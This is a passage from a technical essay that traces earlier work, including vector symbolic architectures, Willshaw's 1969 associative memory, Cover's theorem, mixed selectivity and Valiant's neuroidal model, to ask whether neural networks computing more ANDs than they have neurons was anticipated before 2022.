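Binding thus keeps only d of the d² products in a tensor product. Since every entry is +1 or −1, a ⊙ a is a list of ones, so binding with the same vector twice cancels out. Kleyko and colleagues illustrate this with a record about a country:

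country ⊙ USA + capital ⊙ Washington + currency ⊙ USD.

Multiplying the record by "currency" turns the last term into USD and the other two into vectors that look random. With 10,000 entries, the result's similarity to USD, measured as the dot product divided by d, is about 1, and its similarity to any unrelated item is typically less than 0.02.

Kleyko and colleagues call "computing in superposition" the distinguishing feature of VSAs. They mean that a vector operation can search or transform many or all elements of a data structure in parallel, whereas a conventional program would handle them one at a time. Their simplest example is a Bloom filter, in which one comparison tests a query against every stored item. Under the definitions used so far, this example is only storage with a readout, so the phrase covers much more than the claim about neurons.

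They also cite work that stores the weights of several neural networks in one vector, using a different permutation as each network's key. This would satisfy van Gelder's definition of superposed knowledge, but one extracts a network with its key before running it, so the networks share storage but not neurons.

### One multiplication, many items

Operations on bundles work in parallel because binding distributes over addition:

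x ⊙ (a + b + c) = x ⊙ a + x ⊙ b + x ⊙ c.

One multiplication binds x to every item in the bundle. But if x is fixed, this applies the same function to each item, and the function is linear because it only flips the signs of certain entries. Applying different functions to different items requires a more complex second factor.

Kleyko and colleagues' example of searching for a short string inside a longer one has such a factor. The method uses a nondeterministic automaton, an abstract machine that can be in several states at once and changes states as it reads letters. For the text "hello", it has six states, q₀ to q₅, where qᵢ means that the last letter matched was letter i of the text. A single vector stores all five transitions:

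β = q₀ ⊙ h ⊙ ρ(q₁) + q₁ ⊙ e ⊙ ρ(q₂) + q₂ ⊙ l ⊙ ρ(q₃) + q₃ ⊙ l ⊙ ρ(q₄) + q₄ ⊙ o ⊙ ρ(q₅).

A search for "lo" goes as follows.

1. Start with p = q₀ + q₁ + … + q₅, because a match could begin anywhere.
2. For the letter "l", replace p with ρ⁻¹(p ⊙ β ⊙ l). In the third term of β, q₂ and l both cancel, which leaves ρ(q₃), and undoing the permutation gives q₃. The fourth term gives q₄ in the same way. The new p is q₃ + q₄ plus noise, so the search is following both l's in "hello" at once.
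3. For the letter "o", do the same again. Only q₄ has a transition for "o", so the result is q₅ plus noise.
4. Compare the result with the state vectors. A clear match with q₅ means that "lo" occurs at the end of the text. A search for "le" would leave only noise.

The noise grows quickly. After the letter "l", multiplying six states by five transitions gives 30 terms, of which only two are useful. With 10,000 entries, the other 28 cause a typical error of about 0.05 when reading a state. After "o", there are 150 terms and the error is about 0.12. In general, each further letter of the query multiplies the error by about √n, where n is the length of the text.

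Kleyko and colleagues couldn't simulate this version with vectors large enough to give reasonable accuracy, so they added a step that reduces the noise after each letter. With 30-letter queries, the modified version's accuracy approached 100% as the vectors got larger, and longer texts needed larger vectors. They offer the method as an illustration and acknowledge that conventional algorithms solve this problem with less computation.

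Each transition is an AND. The machine enters q₃, for example, if it was in q₂ and the next letter is "l". The multiplication computes a different conjunction for each state, and both its input and its output are compressed. But it doesn't compute more conjunctions than there are neurons, except perhaps by a small factor. The vector β has to store every transition, and Kleyko and colleagues note that the number of items one can retrieve from a bundle grows only about linearly with d.

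Adler and Shavit's bit counting explains this limit. Specifying an arbitrary list of n transitions takes on the order of n log n bits, but β has only d entries, each a fairly small whole number. A full weight matrix has d² entries and can specify far more.

### Clean-up memory

VSAs usually remove noise with a clean-up memory, which compares a noisy vector with a stored list of items and replaces it with the closest one. Kleyko and colleagues compare this with digital computers, which push each component back to a standard value after every step. A clean-up memory corrects the whole vector instead. If the closest item is the right one, this removes all the noise, so errors don't build up over a long calculation.

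But searching a list requires scoring every item and comparing the scores. For 100,000 items, a straightforward network would need a layer of at least 100,000 nonlinear units, even if the vectors had only 10,000 entries. Every clean-up therefore expands the code to one unit per item, which breaks the condition that inputs and outputs stay compressed.

The modified string search uses a different clean-up, which replaces p with the sum of all the state vectors, each weighted by its similarity to p. It applies no nonlinearity to the similarities, so a single d × d matrix can do the whole step. Adler and Shavit combine decoding and encoding in the same way.

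However, such a linear step can remove noise only if there are fewer states than dimensions, because otherwise the state vectors generally span the whole space. By a rough calculation, reading a letter multiplies the variance of the noise by n, and the clean-up multiplies it by n/d, so the noise stays bounded only if d is greater than about n². A text of 100 letters would need more than 10,000 neurons for its 100 transitions.

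Resonator networks, which Kleyko and colleagues expect to become important for hard search problems, add a nonlinearity after the matrix. Given a product a ⊙ b ⊙ c, a resonator has to find which item from each of three lists went into it. Each guess can be a weighted bundle of many candidates. To improve the guess for a, the network multiplies the product by its current guesses for b and c, applies the clean-up matrix for the first list, and takes the sign of each entry:

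new guess for a = sign(AAᵀ(product ⊙ guess for b ⊙ guess for c)),

where the columns of A are the items in the list. If the guesses for b and c are right, both cancel and leave a. Repeating this for all three lists gradually removes the wrong candidates.

A resonator applies its nonlinear step to the d entries of the vector, so it doesn't need a unit for each item. But it looks for only one combination, and Kleyko and colleagues report that the number of combinations it can search grows as d². With three lists of equal length, the length of each list can grow only as d^(2/3), so for large d each list contains fewer items than the network has neurons. A clean-up can therefore stay compressed, but neither of these compressed versions handles more items than neurons.

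### Multiplying a bundle by itself

VSAs come closest to U-AND when both factors are bundles. Kleyko and colleagues use such a product to represent all combinations of two sets:

(a + b + c + d + e) ⊙ (x + y + z).

Multiplying this out gives all 15 pairs, from a ⊙ x to e ⊙ z. Smolensky's networks have to avoid these combinations, but here they are the intended result. Forming the two sums and multiplying them takes seven vector operations, whereas forming the pairs separately and adding them takes 29.

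If each set comes from its own list of 10,000 possible items, there are 100 million possible pairs. With 10,000 entries in each vector, the readout for any one pair has a typical error of about √15/100, or 0.04, so 10,000 multiplications make 100 million ANDs readable. Kleyko and colleagues count the operations saved rather than the ANDs made readable. They warn that the vectors must grow in proportion to the number of pairs in the product for all of those pairs to be retrievable. Only the 15 active pairs, out of the 100 million possible ones, count toward that number.

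A bundle multiplied by itself gives the ANDs within a single list. The calculation that follows doesn't come from any of the works discussed here, though it uses only standard VSA operations. Give each of m features a random vector vᵢ of +1s and −1s, and let features 1, 2 and 3 be active, so that h = v₁ + v₂ + v₃. Then

h ⊙ h = 3 · **1** + 2(v₁ ⊙ v₂ + v₁ ⊙ v₃ + v₂ ⊙ v₃),

where **1** is a list of ones. Subtracting 3 from every entry and halving the result leaves a vector g, which is the bundle of all active pairs:

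g = v₁ ⊙ v₂ + v₁ ⊙ v₃ + v₂ ⊙ v₃.

The readout for the AND of k and l is (vₖ ⊙ vₗ) · g/d. If both features are active, their binding contributes exactly 1. Each other binding contributes a random error of about 1/√d. With d = 10,000 and three active features, the total error is about √3/100, or 0.02.

With 100,000 features, the 10,000 products make about five billion ANDs readable. Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random terms, shows that randomly chosen vectors will almost certainly keep every readout within 1/4 of the correct value on every input with exactly three active features. The layer would therefore meet the accuracy standard of Hänni and colleagues as well as the first three conditions.

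This is the squaring layer described earlier for compressed sensing, written in VSA notation and with ten times as many neurons. The notation makes clear that binding two feature vectors gives the readout vector for their AND, so the readout vectors don't have to be designed separately. The output is a bundle like the input, with one binding for each true AND.

The multiplications aren't essential either. With three active features, every entry of h is 1, −1, 3 or −3, and for these values (h² − 3)/2 equals 2|h| − 3. Two ReLUs per entry can compute the absolute value, and so give exactly the same g. One ReLU per entry is enough if a typical error of 0.04 is acceptable, and the layer is then a version of Hänni and colleagues' random ReLU layer with weights of +1 and −1. With squares, however, the readout for a true AND stays near 1 for any number of active features, although the noise increases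 to about 0.07 with ten.

### Did anyone draw this conclusion before 2022?

The operations are decades old, and the phrase "computing in superposition" doesn't come from *Toy Models of Superposition*. Kleyko and colleagues use it in a paper that their journal received in April 2022, five months before *Toy Models* appeared. But neither they nor Smolensky asks how many nonlinear functions a given number of units can compute, and without that question it is easy to overlook the five billion ANDs.

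VSA users also had practical reasons not to multiply a bundle by itself. A vector cancels when bound to itself, so Kleyko and colleagues list permuting it first as a rule of thumb. And someone storing a record about a country wants three particular bindings, so any others are noise that makes the record harder to read.

Still, someone may have stated the result earlier. Kleyko and colleagues describe VSA methods as scattered throughout the literature. They also say that VSAs can express compressed sensing, randomized kernel methods and networks with random hidden layers. Someone in one of those fields could therefore have reached the same conclusion in different terms.

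### What happens in the next layer

Self-multiplication doesn't solve the problem of depth. Squaring g cancels any feature that two pairs share, as in (v₁ ⊙ v₂) ⊙ (v₁ ⊙ v₃) = v₂ ⊙ v₃, so these products don't give ANDs of more features. With three active features, g ⊙ g is exactly 3 · **1** + 2g, which contains nothing new.

The next layer therefore needs new vectors for the ANDs it will use. A d × d matrix can provide them by reading each chosen AND from g and adding a new random vector scaled by the reading. The small errors in the readings of false ANDs add up. Suppose the matrix selects 30,000 ANDs, three times the number of neurons, and three of them are true. By the same kind of estimate as before, a second squaring gives readouts with a typical error of about 0.08. After a third squaring, the error is about 1.5 times the signal.

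Neither the list search nor the linear clean-up helps here. Searching a list of 30,000 items takes more units than the layer has, and the linear clean-up removes no noise because 30,000 random vectors span all 10,000 dimensions. Hänni and colleagues solve this problem by rounding each neuron, and Adler and Shavit solve it by applying thresholds to a sparse code.

The table compares the main methods with the five conditions.

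| Method | More nonlinear functions than neurons | Several features active | Inputs and outputs compressed | Chainable | Found by training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor product binding | Yes, if the codes overlap | No, one filler and one role per multiplication | Yes, if the codes overlap | No, each binding enlarges the vector | No |
| Linear operations on tensor products | No | Yes | No, the roles must be independent | Yes | No |
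| String search | No, roughly one transition per neuron at most | Yes | Yes | Yes, if d is greater than about n² | No |
| Product of two bundles, or of a bundle with itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the noise soon exceeds the signal | No |

### Binding in trained networks

Researchers have only recently begun to connect these schemes with the features found in language models. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) point out that a sum of feature vectors can't distinguish a duck sitting on a capybara from a capybara sitting on a duck. They survey older ways of encoding such relations, including one that represents an ordered pair as Ax + By, where A and B are fixed matrices. They note that a language model's attention layers, which move information between words, do something similar.

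This kind of binding is linear, so it isn't computation in the sense used here, but it could affect counts of a model's features. If the model represents two items as x + Ay, a concept with direction v also appears with direction Av whenever it belongs to the second item. A method that looks for directions would count the concept twice. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features and leave open how common they are in real networks. Anyone who claims that a model computes more functions than it has neurons would first have to check that the functions aren't echoes of one another.

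MIMONets, introduced in 2023, use binding to let one neural network process several inputs at once. The network binds each input, such as an image, to its own key, adds the results, processes the sum, and then unbinds a separate output for each input. Because the network's layers are nonlinear, the distributive law no longer keeps the inputs apart, so the network has to learn to separate them during training. MIMONets came too late to be a precursor. They also save a different resource, since they apply the same function to several inputs in one pass, whereas a U-AND layer computes many functions of a single input.

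## Did earlier models of memory and neural populations compute with shared neurons?

Theorists of biological memory built models in which memories share neurons, to explain why damage to a few cells does not erase particular memories. They did this long before anyone used sharing to reduce the number of neurons a computation needs. One of their networks, from 1969, uses nearly the same weight matrix as Adler and Shavit's permutation network. Later work on random neural populations and on concepts as overlapping sets of neurons contains much of the mechanism behind universal AND, though the researchers were mostly answering other questions.

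### An associative memory with on-off weights

*Non-Holographic Associative Memory* (Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins, 1969) describes a network that recalls one pattern from another. It has d input units, d output units and a switch between each input unit and each output unit. Storing a pair of patterns activates k input units and k output units and turns on the k² switches between them. Switches that are already on stay on. To recall the output pattern, one activates the k input units of the cue. Each output unit counts the active inputs connected to it by switches that are on, and fires if the count is k.

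Willshaw (1971), in *Models of Distributed Associative Memory*, reprints the paper, which includes an example with eight units on each side and these four pairs:

| Cue | Stored output | Recalled output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 6, 7 | 3, 4, 6, 7 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 1, 5, 7 | 1, 5, 7 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 2, 3, 6 | 2, 3, 6 |
| 1, 3, 7 | 3, 4, 8 | 3, 4, 8 |

The only mistake is in the first row, where output unit 3 turns on when it should not. Storing the third pair opened the switch from input 2 to unit 3, and storing the fourth opened the switches from inputs 1 and 3. All the inputs in the first cue can therefore reach unit 3, although no stored pair links that cue to it. Bloom filters produce false positives in the same way.

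The capacity follows from how quickly the switches fill up. Each random pair turns on a given switch with probability k²/d², so after R pairs the fraction p of switches that are on satisfies

1 − p = exp(−Rk²/d²).

A unit that doesn't belong to the correct output fires only if all k of its relevant switches are on, which has probability pᵏ. The memory holds the most information when half of the switches are on. Setting p = 1/2 gives

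R = (d²/k²) ln 2.

With 1,000 units and 10 active per pattern, R is about 6,900 pairs. The other 990 output units each have a 1/1,024 chance of firing by accident, so a recall activates about one wrong unit. With a million units and 20 active, Willshaw and his co-authors calculate that the network can store about 1.5 billion pairs.

### The same matrix as the permutation network

In Adler and Shavit's permutation network, one matrix turns the codeword of each active feature i into that of its destination π(i). If cᵢ is the codeword of feature i as a column of 0s and 1s, and rᵢ is its number of 1s, that matrix is

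T = Σᵢ c_π(i) cᵢᵀ/rᵢ.

Each term connects the neurons of one codeword to the neurons of another. Willshaw's matrix contains the same connections, but no entry exceeds 1, however many pairs use it. Both networks then apply thresholds to restore the code.

The two networks also scale alike. Recall is accurate if k is about log₂ d, so the number of pairs grows as d²/log²d. Storing R pairs therefore takes a width of about √R log R, the same as Adler and Shavit's width for permuting R features.

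The memory in the 1969 analysis can use up to 69% of the information capacity of its switches, but this figure applies to storing arbitrary output patterns. In the example with 1,000 units, specifying each pattern takes about 78 bits, so 6,900 patterns use about 54% of the million switches' capacity. A permutation needs only about 11 bits per output, because each output comes from a known list of codewords. By Adler and Shavit's counting argument, a million bits could be enough to permute about 68,000 features, ten times as many as the network handles.

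Thresholds are essential to this capacity. Willshaw had earlier studied a linear memory whose recalled signals were very noisy, and in 1970 he and his colleagues wrote that a purely linear device could not clean up its output as their threshold units did. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) similarly attributes the nearly quadratic capacity of Adler and Shavit's more recent construction to thresholding after each stage, and contrasts it with the d^1.5 capacity of the approximately linear scheme by Hänni and colleagues.

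Memories linked in a chain must each store fewer pairs. At 6,900 pairs, a cue with one false unit produces about six false units in the next output, and a cue with six produces more than 200. At 3,500 pairs, only about 30% of the switches are on. A false unit then appears in about one recall in a hundred and usually causes no others, so the chain works with 3.5 pairs per output unit.

A network loses more capacity when it must tolerate missing units. For a network with a million units, Willshaw and his co-authors calculate that patterns need 84 active units instead of 20 if half of each cue may be missing. The capacity falls from 1.7 billion pairs to 39 million.

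The published analysis covers one cue at a time. With two cues at once, 20 inputs are active, and a threshold of 10 lets more than half of the unrelated output units fire when the memory is half full. At 1,500 pairs, however, two cues activate an average of only about half a false output unit. This average accounts for some units belonging to more patterns than others. A lightly loaded memory can therefore recall two patterns at once and still hold more pairs than it has output units.

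### Does recall count as computation?

Whether the memory computes more functions than it has neurons depends on what counts as a feature. If each cue is a feature, recall turns one feature into another without combining any, so it fails the first condition, just as a permutation does. If the input units are the features, recognizing a cue is an AND of ten of them, and one could read roughly 6,900 ANDs from 1,000 threshold units by averaging over the output patterns. Hinton and colleagues' word-set layer has the same partial success, and each of its inputs also matches one entry on a list.

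Adler and Shavit distinguish their task from memorizing such a list. According to results they cite, a network can memorize Q arbitrary input-output pairs with about √Q neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. To memorize all the answers to a set of AND questions, it would need one pair for every permitted input. With m features and two active at a time, that is about m²/2 pairs and therefore about m neurons, so superposition would save almost no neurons.

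But an associative memory can compute ANDs without listing every input, if one stores only the wanted combinations. The 1969 paper doesn't consider this use, though its storage rule covers it. Suppose 2,000 features each have a codeword of ten units among 1,000 inputs, and the network has to compute 3,000 chosen ANDs, with each feature taking part in three. For each AND:

1. Combine the codewords of its two features into a cue with about 20 active units.
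2. Choose a new codeword of ten output units for the result.
3. Store the pair in the usual way, but require 20 inputs for an output unit to fire.

About 45% of the switches end up on. When two features are active, the output units most likely to fire wrongly are those that serve other ANDs of either feature, because they already receive ten inputs. Such a unit fires wrongly only if its ten switches from the other feature are all on, which has a chance of about 1 in 3,000. Only a few dozen units are in this position, so false firing is rare. The 1,000 output units therefore compute three times as many ANDs, and both the inputs and the outputs are compressed. This is essentially Adler and Shavit's method for features that take part in few ANDs.

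Giles Brindley came close to this use in 1969. According to Willshaw and his colleagues, Brindley designed nerve-net models to learn about 100,000 three-word sequences from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, so that the first two words would evoke the third. Recalling the third word requires a conjunction of the first two. Brindley showed that his preferred model used its modifiable synapses (the connections between neurons that learning can change) efficiently, but this result concerns storage per synapse and doesn't establish that the model computed more conjunctions than it had cells.

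A single threshold unit in such a memory also can't learn every classification. If two cues make an output unit fire, any third cue made up entirely of inputs from those two will too, as in the eight-unit example. Willshaw and his co-authors discuss a standard solution, which is to put a layer of "masks" in front of the memory. Each mask computes the AND of a chosen set of inputs, outputting 1 only when all of them are active.

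They compare these masks with the granule cells in David Marr's 1969 theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. In that theory, each granule cell responds to a combination of only four or five input fibers. A Purkinje cell, which learns how to respond to the combinations, receives connections from hundreds of thousands of granule cells. This design uses many neurons to make combinations available, whereas computation in superposition is supposed to save neurons.

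### Why random nonlinear neurons make combinations readable

Granule cells can make combinations of features readable without anyone choosing which combinations to encode. Two features with values 0 or 1 have four possible combinations. Each linear neuron's activity has the form ax₁ + bx₂ + c, so a population of linear neurons has only three independent response patterns, however large it is, and no weighted sum of them gives exclusive or. One neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) adds a fourth pattern, and a linear readout can then produce all 16 Boolean functions of the two features.

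Each new random nonlinear neuron is likely to add another such pattern until there are as many patterns as distinct inputs. A linear readout can then assign each input any value.

Thomas Cover had already worked out what happens when there are more inputs than neurons. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, studied which divisions of binary points into two classes a threshold unit can separate, and also considered curved boundaries such as quadratic surfaces. His theorem of 1965 counts the separable divisions of n points in d dimensions:

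C(n, d) = 2 Σⱼ₌₀^(d−1) (n−1 choose j).

Cover's theorem requires the points to be in general position, with no unusual alignments that reduce their dimension. If the number of points, n, is at most the number of dimensions, d, every division is separable. If n is 2d, exactly half are. A large-number approximation in the lecture notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* shows how sharply this fraction falls as n grows past 2d. With 1,000 neurons, a readout can produce half of all divisions of 2,000 inputs, but only about one in 100,000 divisions of 2,200 inputs.

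By this measure, a population can easily have more functions than neurons. If 24 neurons have independent response patterns to 24 inputs, all 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, Boolean functions on those inputs are readable. The theorem limits the number of inputs for which readouts can produce every combination of answers.

U-AND requires only a particular set of functions to be readable, but on far more inputs. The worked example, with 1,000 features of which three are active, has about 166 million possible inputs and only 10,000 neurons. Almost none of the possible divisions of those inputs are linearly separable, yet a linear readout followed by a threshold classifies nearly all cases correctly for each of the 499,500 ANDs. Cover's count doesn't predict this, because it gives the number of readable functions but doesn't show whether a particular structured family is among them.

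### Mixed selectivity

Neuroscientists have found nonlinear mixing of this kind in the brain. The review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* traces the term "mixed selectivity" to Mattia Rigotti and colleagues, who used it in 2013 for neurons in the prefrontal cortex that respond to combinations of variables. According to the review, purely linear mixing lacks the computational advantages of nonlinear mixing and is rare in recordings.

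Rigotti and colleagues analyzed recordings from monkeys that had to remember a sequence of two objects. Combining the objects with the type of memory test gave 24 conditions. The researchers estimated the number of independent response patterns from how many ways a linear readout could divide the conditions. This estimate was close to the maximum when the monkeys answered correctly and dropped when they made mistakes. This is some evidence that the mixing matters for behavior, though inattention might both degrade the neural code and cause more errors.

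They explicitly presented mixed selectivity as a way to increase the number of input-output functions available to later neurons, which is a claim about computation made nine years before *Toy Models of Superposition*. But the recordings included far more neurons than there were conditions (24), so the combinations didn't need to be compressed.

In the same year, Omri Barak, Rigotti and Stefano Fusi analyzed how sparsely such neurons should respond. Their model neurons received random connections from separate sources of information, such as a stimulus and its context, and fired above a threshold. Raising the threshold makes each neuron respond to fewer inputs, which helps a readout distinguish similar combinations. It also makes the code more sensitive to noise, so two noisy versions of the same input may produce different patterns of activity. In all the realistic cases they analyzed, the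 best compromise was for each neuron to respond to about a tenth of the inputs.

This is sparsity of neurons rather than features. The two are related, because a neuron in a U-AND layer needs two active features to respond, so in the worked example it responds to only about 2.8% of inputs. But Barak and colleagues chose neuron sparsity to balance discrimination against generalization, not to let many conjunctions share neurons.

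The number of neurons needed also grows differently in mixed selectivity than in the random-layer theorem of Hänni and colleagues. If a stimulus and a context can each take 100 values, there are 10,000 combinations. A readout that can divide them into two classes in any way needs nearly 10,000 neurons, or about 5,000 if half of the possible divisions are enough. In the theorem, the layer only has to compute ANDs, so the width it needs hardly depends on the number of features. Mixed selectivity therefore anticipates the theorem's mechanism, but not how few neurons it needs.

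Earlier work also suggests that a network may not use every combination of variables that can be read from its neurons. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* describes simulations of a reservoir, a recurrent network with fixed random connections, in which 99.9% of the 1,000 neurons showed mixed selectivity for choice and task phase. Since mixed selectivity can arise from fixed random connections, finding it in a brain doesn't show that learning produced it.

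*Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixing also makes codes more reliable, even when the task doesn't need a linear readout of combinations. To test this, the study examines recordings from monkeys that had to track two independent features, in a task where no useful readout would have depended on mixing them.

A neuron that helps compute a combination of inputs may not be shared between computations. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, animals navigating a maze had to combine a remembered cue with a visible one, because the direction of the reward was the exclusive or of the two. Relatively few cells could represent this combination accurately. Many of the useful neurons responded to a single type of trial, so they resemble the naive circuit, which has a unit for each combination, more than a shared code.

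### Conjunctions as new sets of neurons

Leslie Valiant introduced his neuroidal model in *Circuits of the Mind* (1994) and developed it in *Memorization and Association on a Realistic Neural Model* (2005). The model represents each concept as a set of neurons in a randomly connected network, and the sets may overlap. An operation called JOIN takes two concepts, A and B, and finds a third set of neurons that happen to receive many connections from both. Those neurons then represent the new concept "A and B".

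Suppose a network has a million neurons and each concept is a random set of 1,000, so that two concepts share about one neuron. If slightly more than 1% of possible connections exist, each neuron receives about ten from any given concept. JOIN could select the neurons with at least 17 connections from A and at least 17 from B. About 3.2% of neurons have that many from a given concept, so about 0.032² × 1,000,000, or 1,000, have that many from both. The new concept is therefore about the same size as each of the originals and can be used in further JOINs.

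Such a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, which is again storage in superposition. Even among ten million random concepts, a typical pair would share only about one neuron, so a readout could tell concepts apart when few of them are active.

Computing with the concepts is harder if the network has to learn each JOIN by strengthening synapses. Applying Willshaw's half-full rule to Valiant's setting gives a rough limit. A JOIN in the example uses at least 34 synapses on each of 1,000 neurons, and the network has about ten billion synapses. With half of them strengthened, it could hold about 200,000 JOINs, far fewer than it has neurons. Concepts of 100 neurons would need only about 800 synapses per JOIN, which would raise the limit to several million JOINs. As in Adler and Shavit's analysis, the number of weights matters more than the number of neurons.

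Before any learning, however, the wiring provides a set of about 1,000 neurons for every pair of concepts. Ten thousand concepts form 50 million pairs, or 50 for every neuron. Suppose a neuron fires whenever it receives at least 17 inputs from each of two active concepts. The whole set for "A and B" is then active when both are present, but only about 3% of it when A appears with some other concept. This is the sparse U-AND construction, with random connections between concepts and neurons in place of single weights. Valiant's aim was to find room for new memories, not to count the conjunctions that were already readable. An ordinary neuron also responds only to its total input, so its threshold would have to rise with the number of active concepts.

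Repeated JOINs are unstable unless something controls the size of the sets. If A and B are each 10% too small in the example, their JOIN has fewer than 200 neurons instead of 1,000. Even a chance variation of 3% in their sizes can change the size of the next set by about half. Valiant analyzed this problem in 2005, and in 2012 he proposed that the hippocampus might regulate the size of new sets.

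Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues avoid it in *Brain Computation by Assemblies of Neurons* (2020), where they call such sets assemblies and the operations on them the assembly calculus. In each brain area, inhibition lets only a fixed number of neurons fire, those with the strongest input. Synapses between neurons that fire one after the other grow stronger, which stabilizes the assembly. A merge operation combines assemblies from two areas into a new one in a third, a role similar to JOIN's.

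Fixing the number of neurons that fire keeps errors in assembly size from building up, but it also largely prevents superposition of activity. If two assemblies in the same area receive equal input, only about half of their neurons can fire, so the calculus normally works with one assembly per area at a time. Associating two assemblies also makes them share more neurons, so overlap represents association. Papadimitriou and colleagues showed that the system can in principle carry out arbitrary computations whose memory grows only as the square root of the number of neurons. Their result doesn't show that the neurons compute more functions than there are neurons.

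### How the candidates score

The following table scores the proposals as their authors presented them, without the extensions calculated above.

| Candidate | More nonlinear functions than neurons | Several features active | Inputs and outputs compressed | Chainable | Found by training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willshaw memory | Only if recognizing a cue counts | No, one cue at a time | Yes | Yes, at a lighter load | Weights only, by a local rule |
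| Random mixed selectivity | Yes, but only for a limited number of inputs | Yes, a few variables | No | Not analyzed | No, the mixing is random |
| Valiant's JOIN | Possible, but not the quantity he analyzed | Yes, two | Yes, with overlapping sets | For a few levels, unless something controls the sizes | By a local rule |
| Assembly calculus | Not shown | One assembly per area | Yes, with overlapping assemblies | Yes, inhibition fixes the sizes | By a local rule |

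"Local rule" in the last column means that a synapse changes according to the activity of the neurons it connects. The Willshaw memory learns its weights this way, but someone has to supply the codewords. The 50-neuron network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim learned its own codewords by gradient descent, which comes closer to meeting the fifth condition.

The modern theorists cite little of this work. Adler and Shavit cite none of it, although they cite Bloom filters and later research on memorization. Hänni and colleagues cite a 2016 review of mixed selectivity by Fusi, Earl Miller and Rigotti, but only for an example of neurons that respond to unrelated inputs. They don't cite Willshaw, Cover or Valiant. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) lists the 2013 study by Rigotti and colleagues and both modern theoretical papers in its references.

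The most significant missing citation is Willshaw. Adler and Shavit write that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first provably correct algorithm for computing a non-trivial function entirely in superposition. The 1969 Willshaw paper contains no competing result for arbitrary lists of ANDs. It came close for permutations, but it estimated the average number of errors for one cue at a time, whereas Adler and Shavit prove exact recovery when two features are active.
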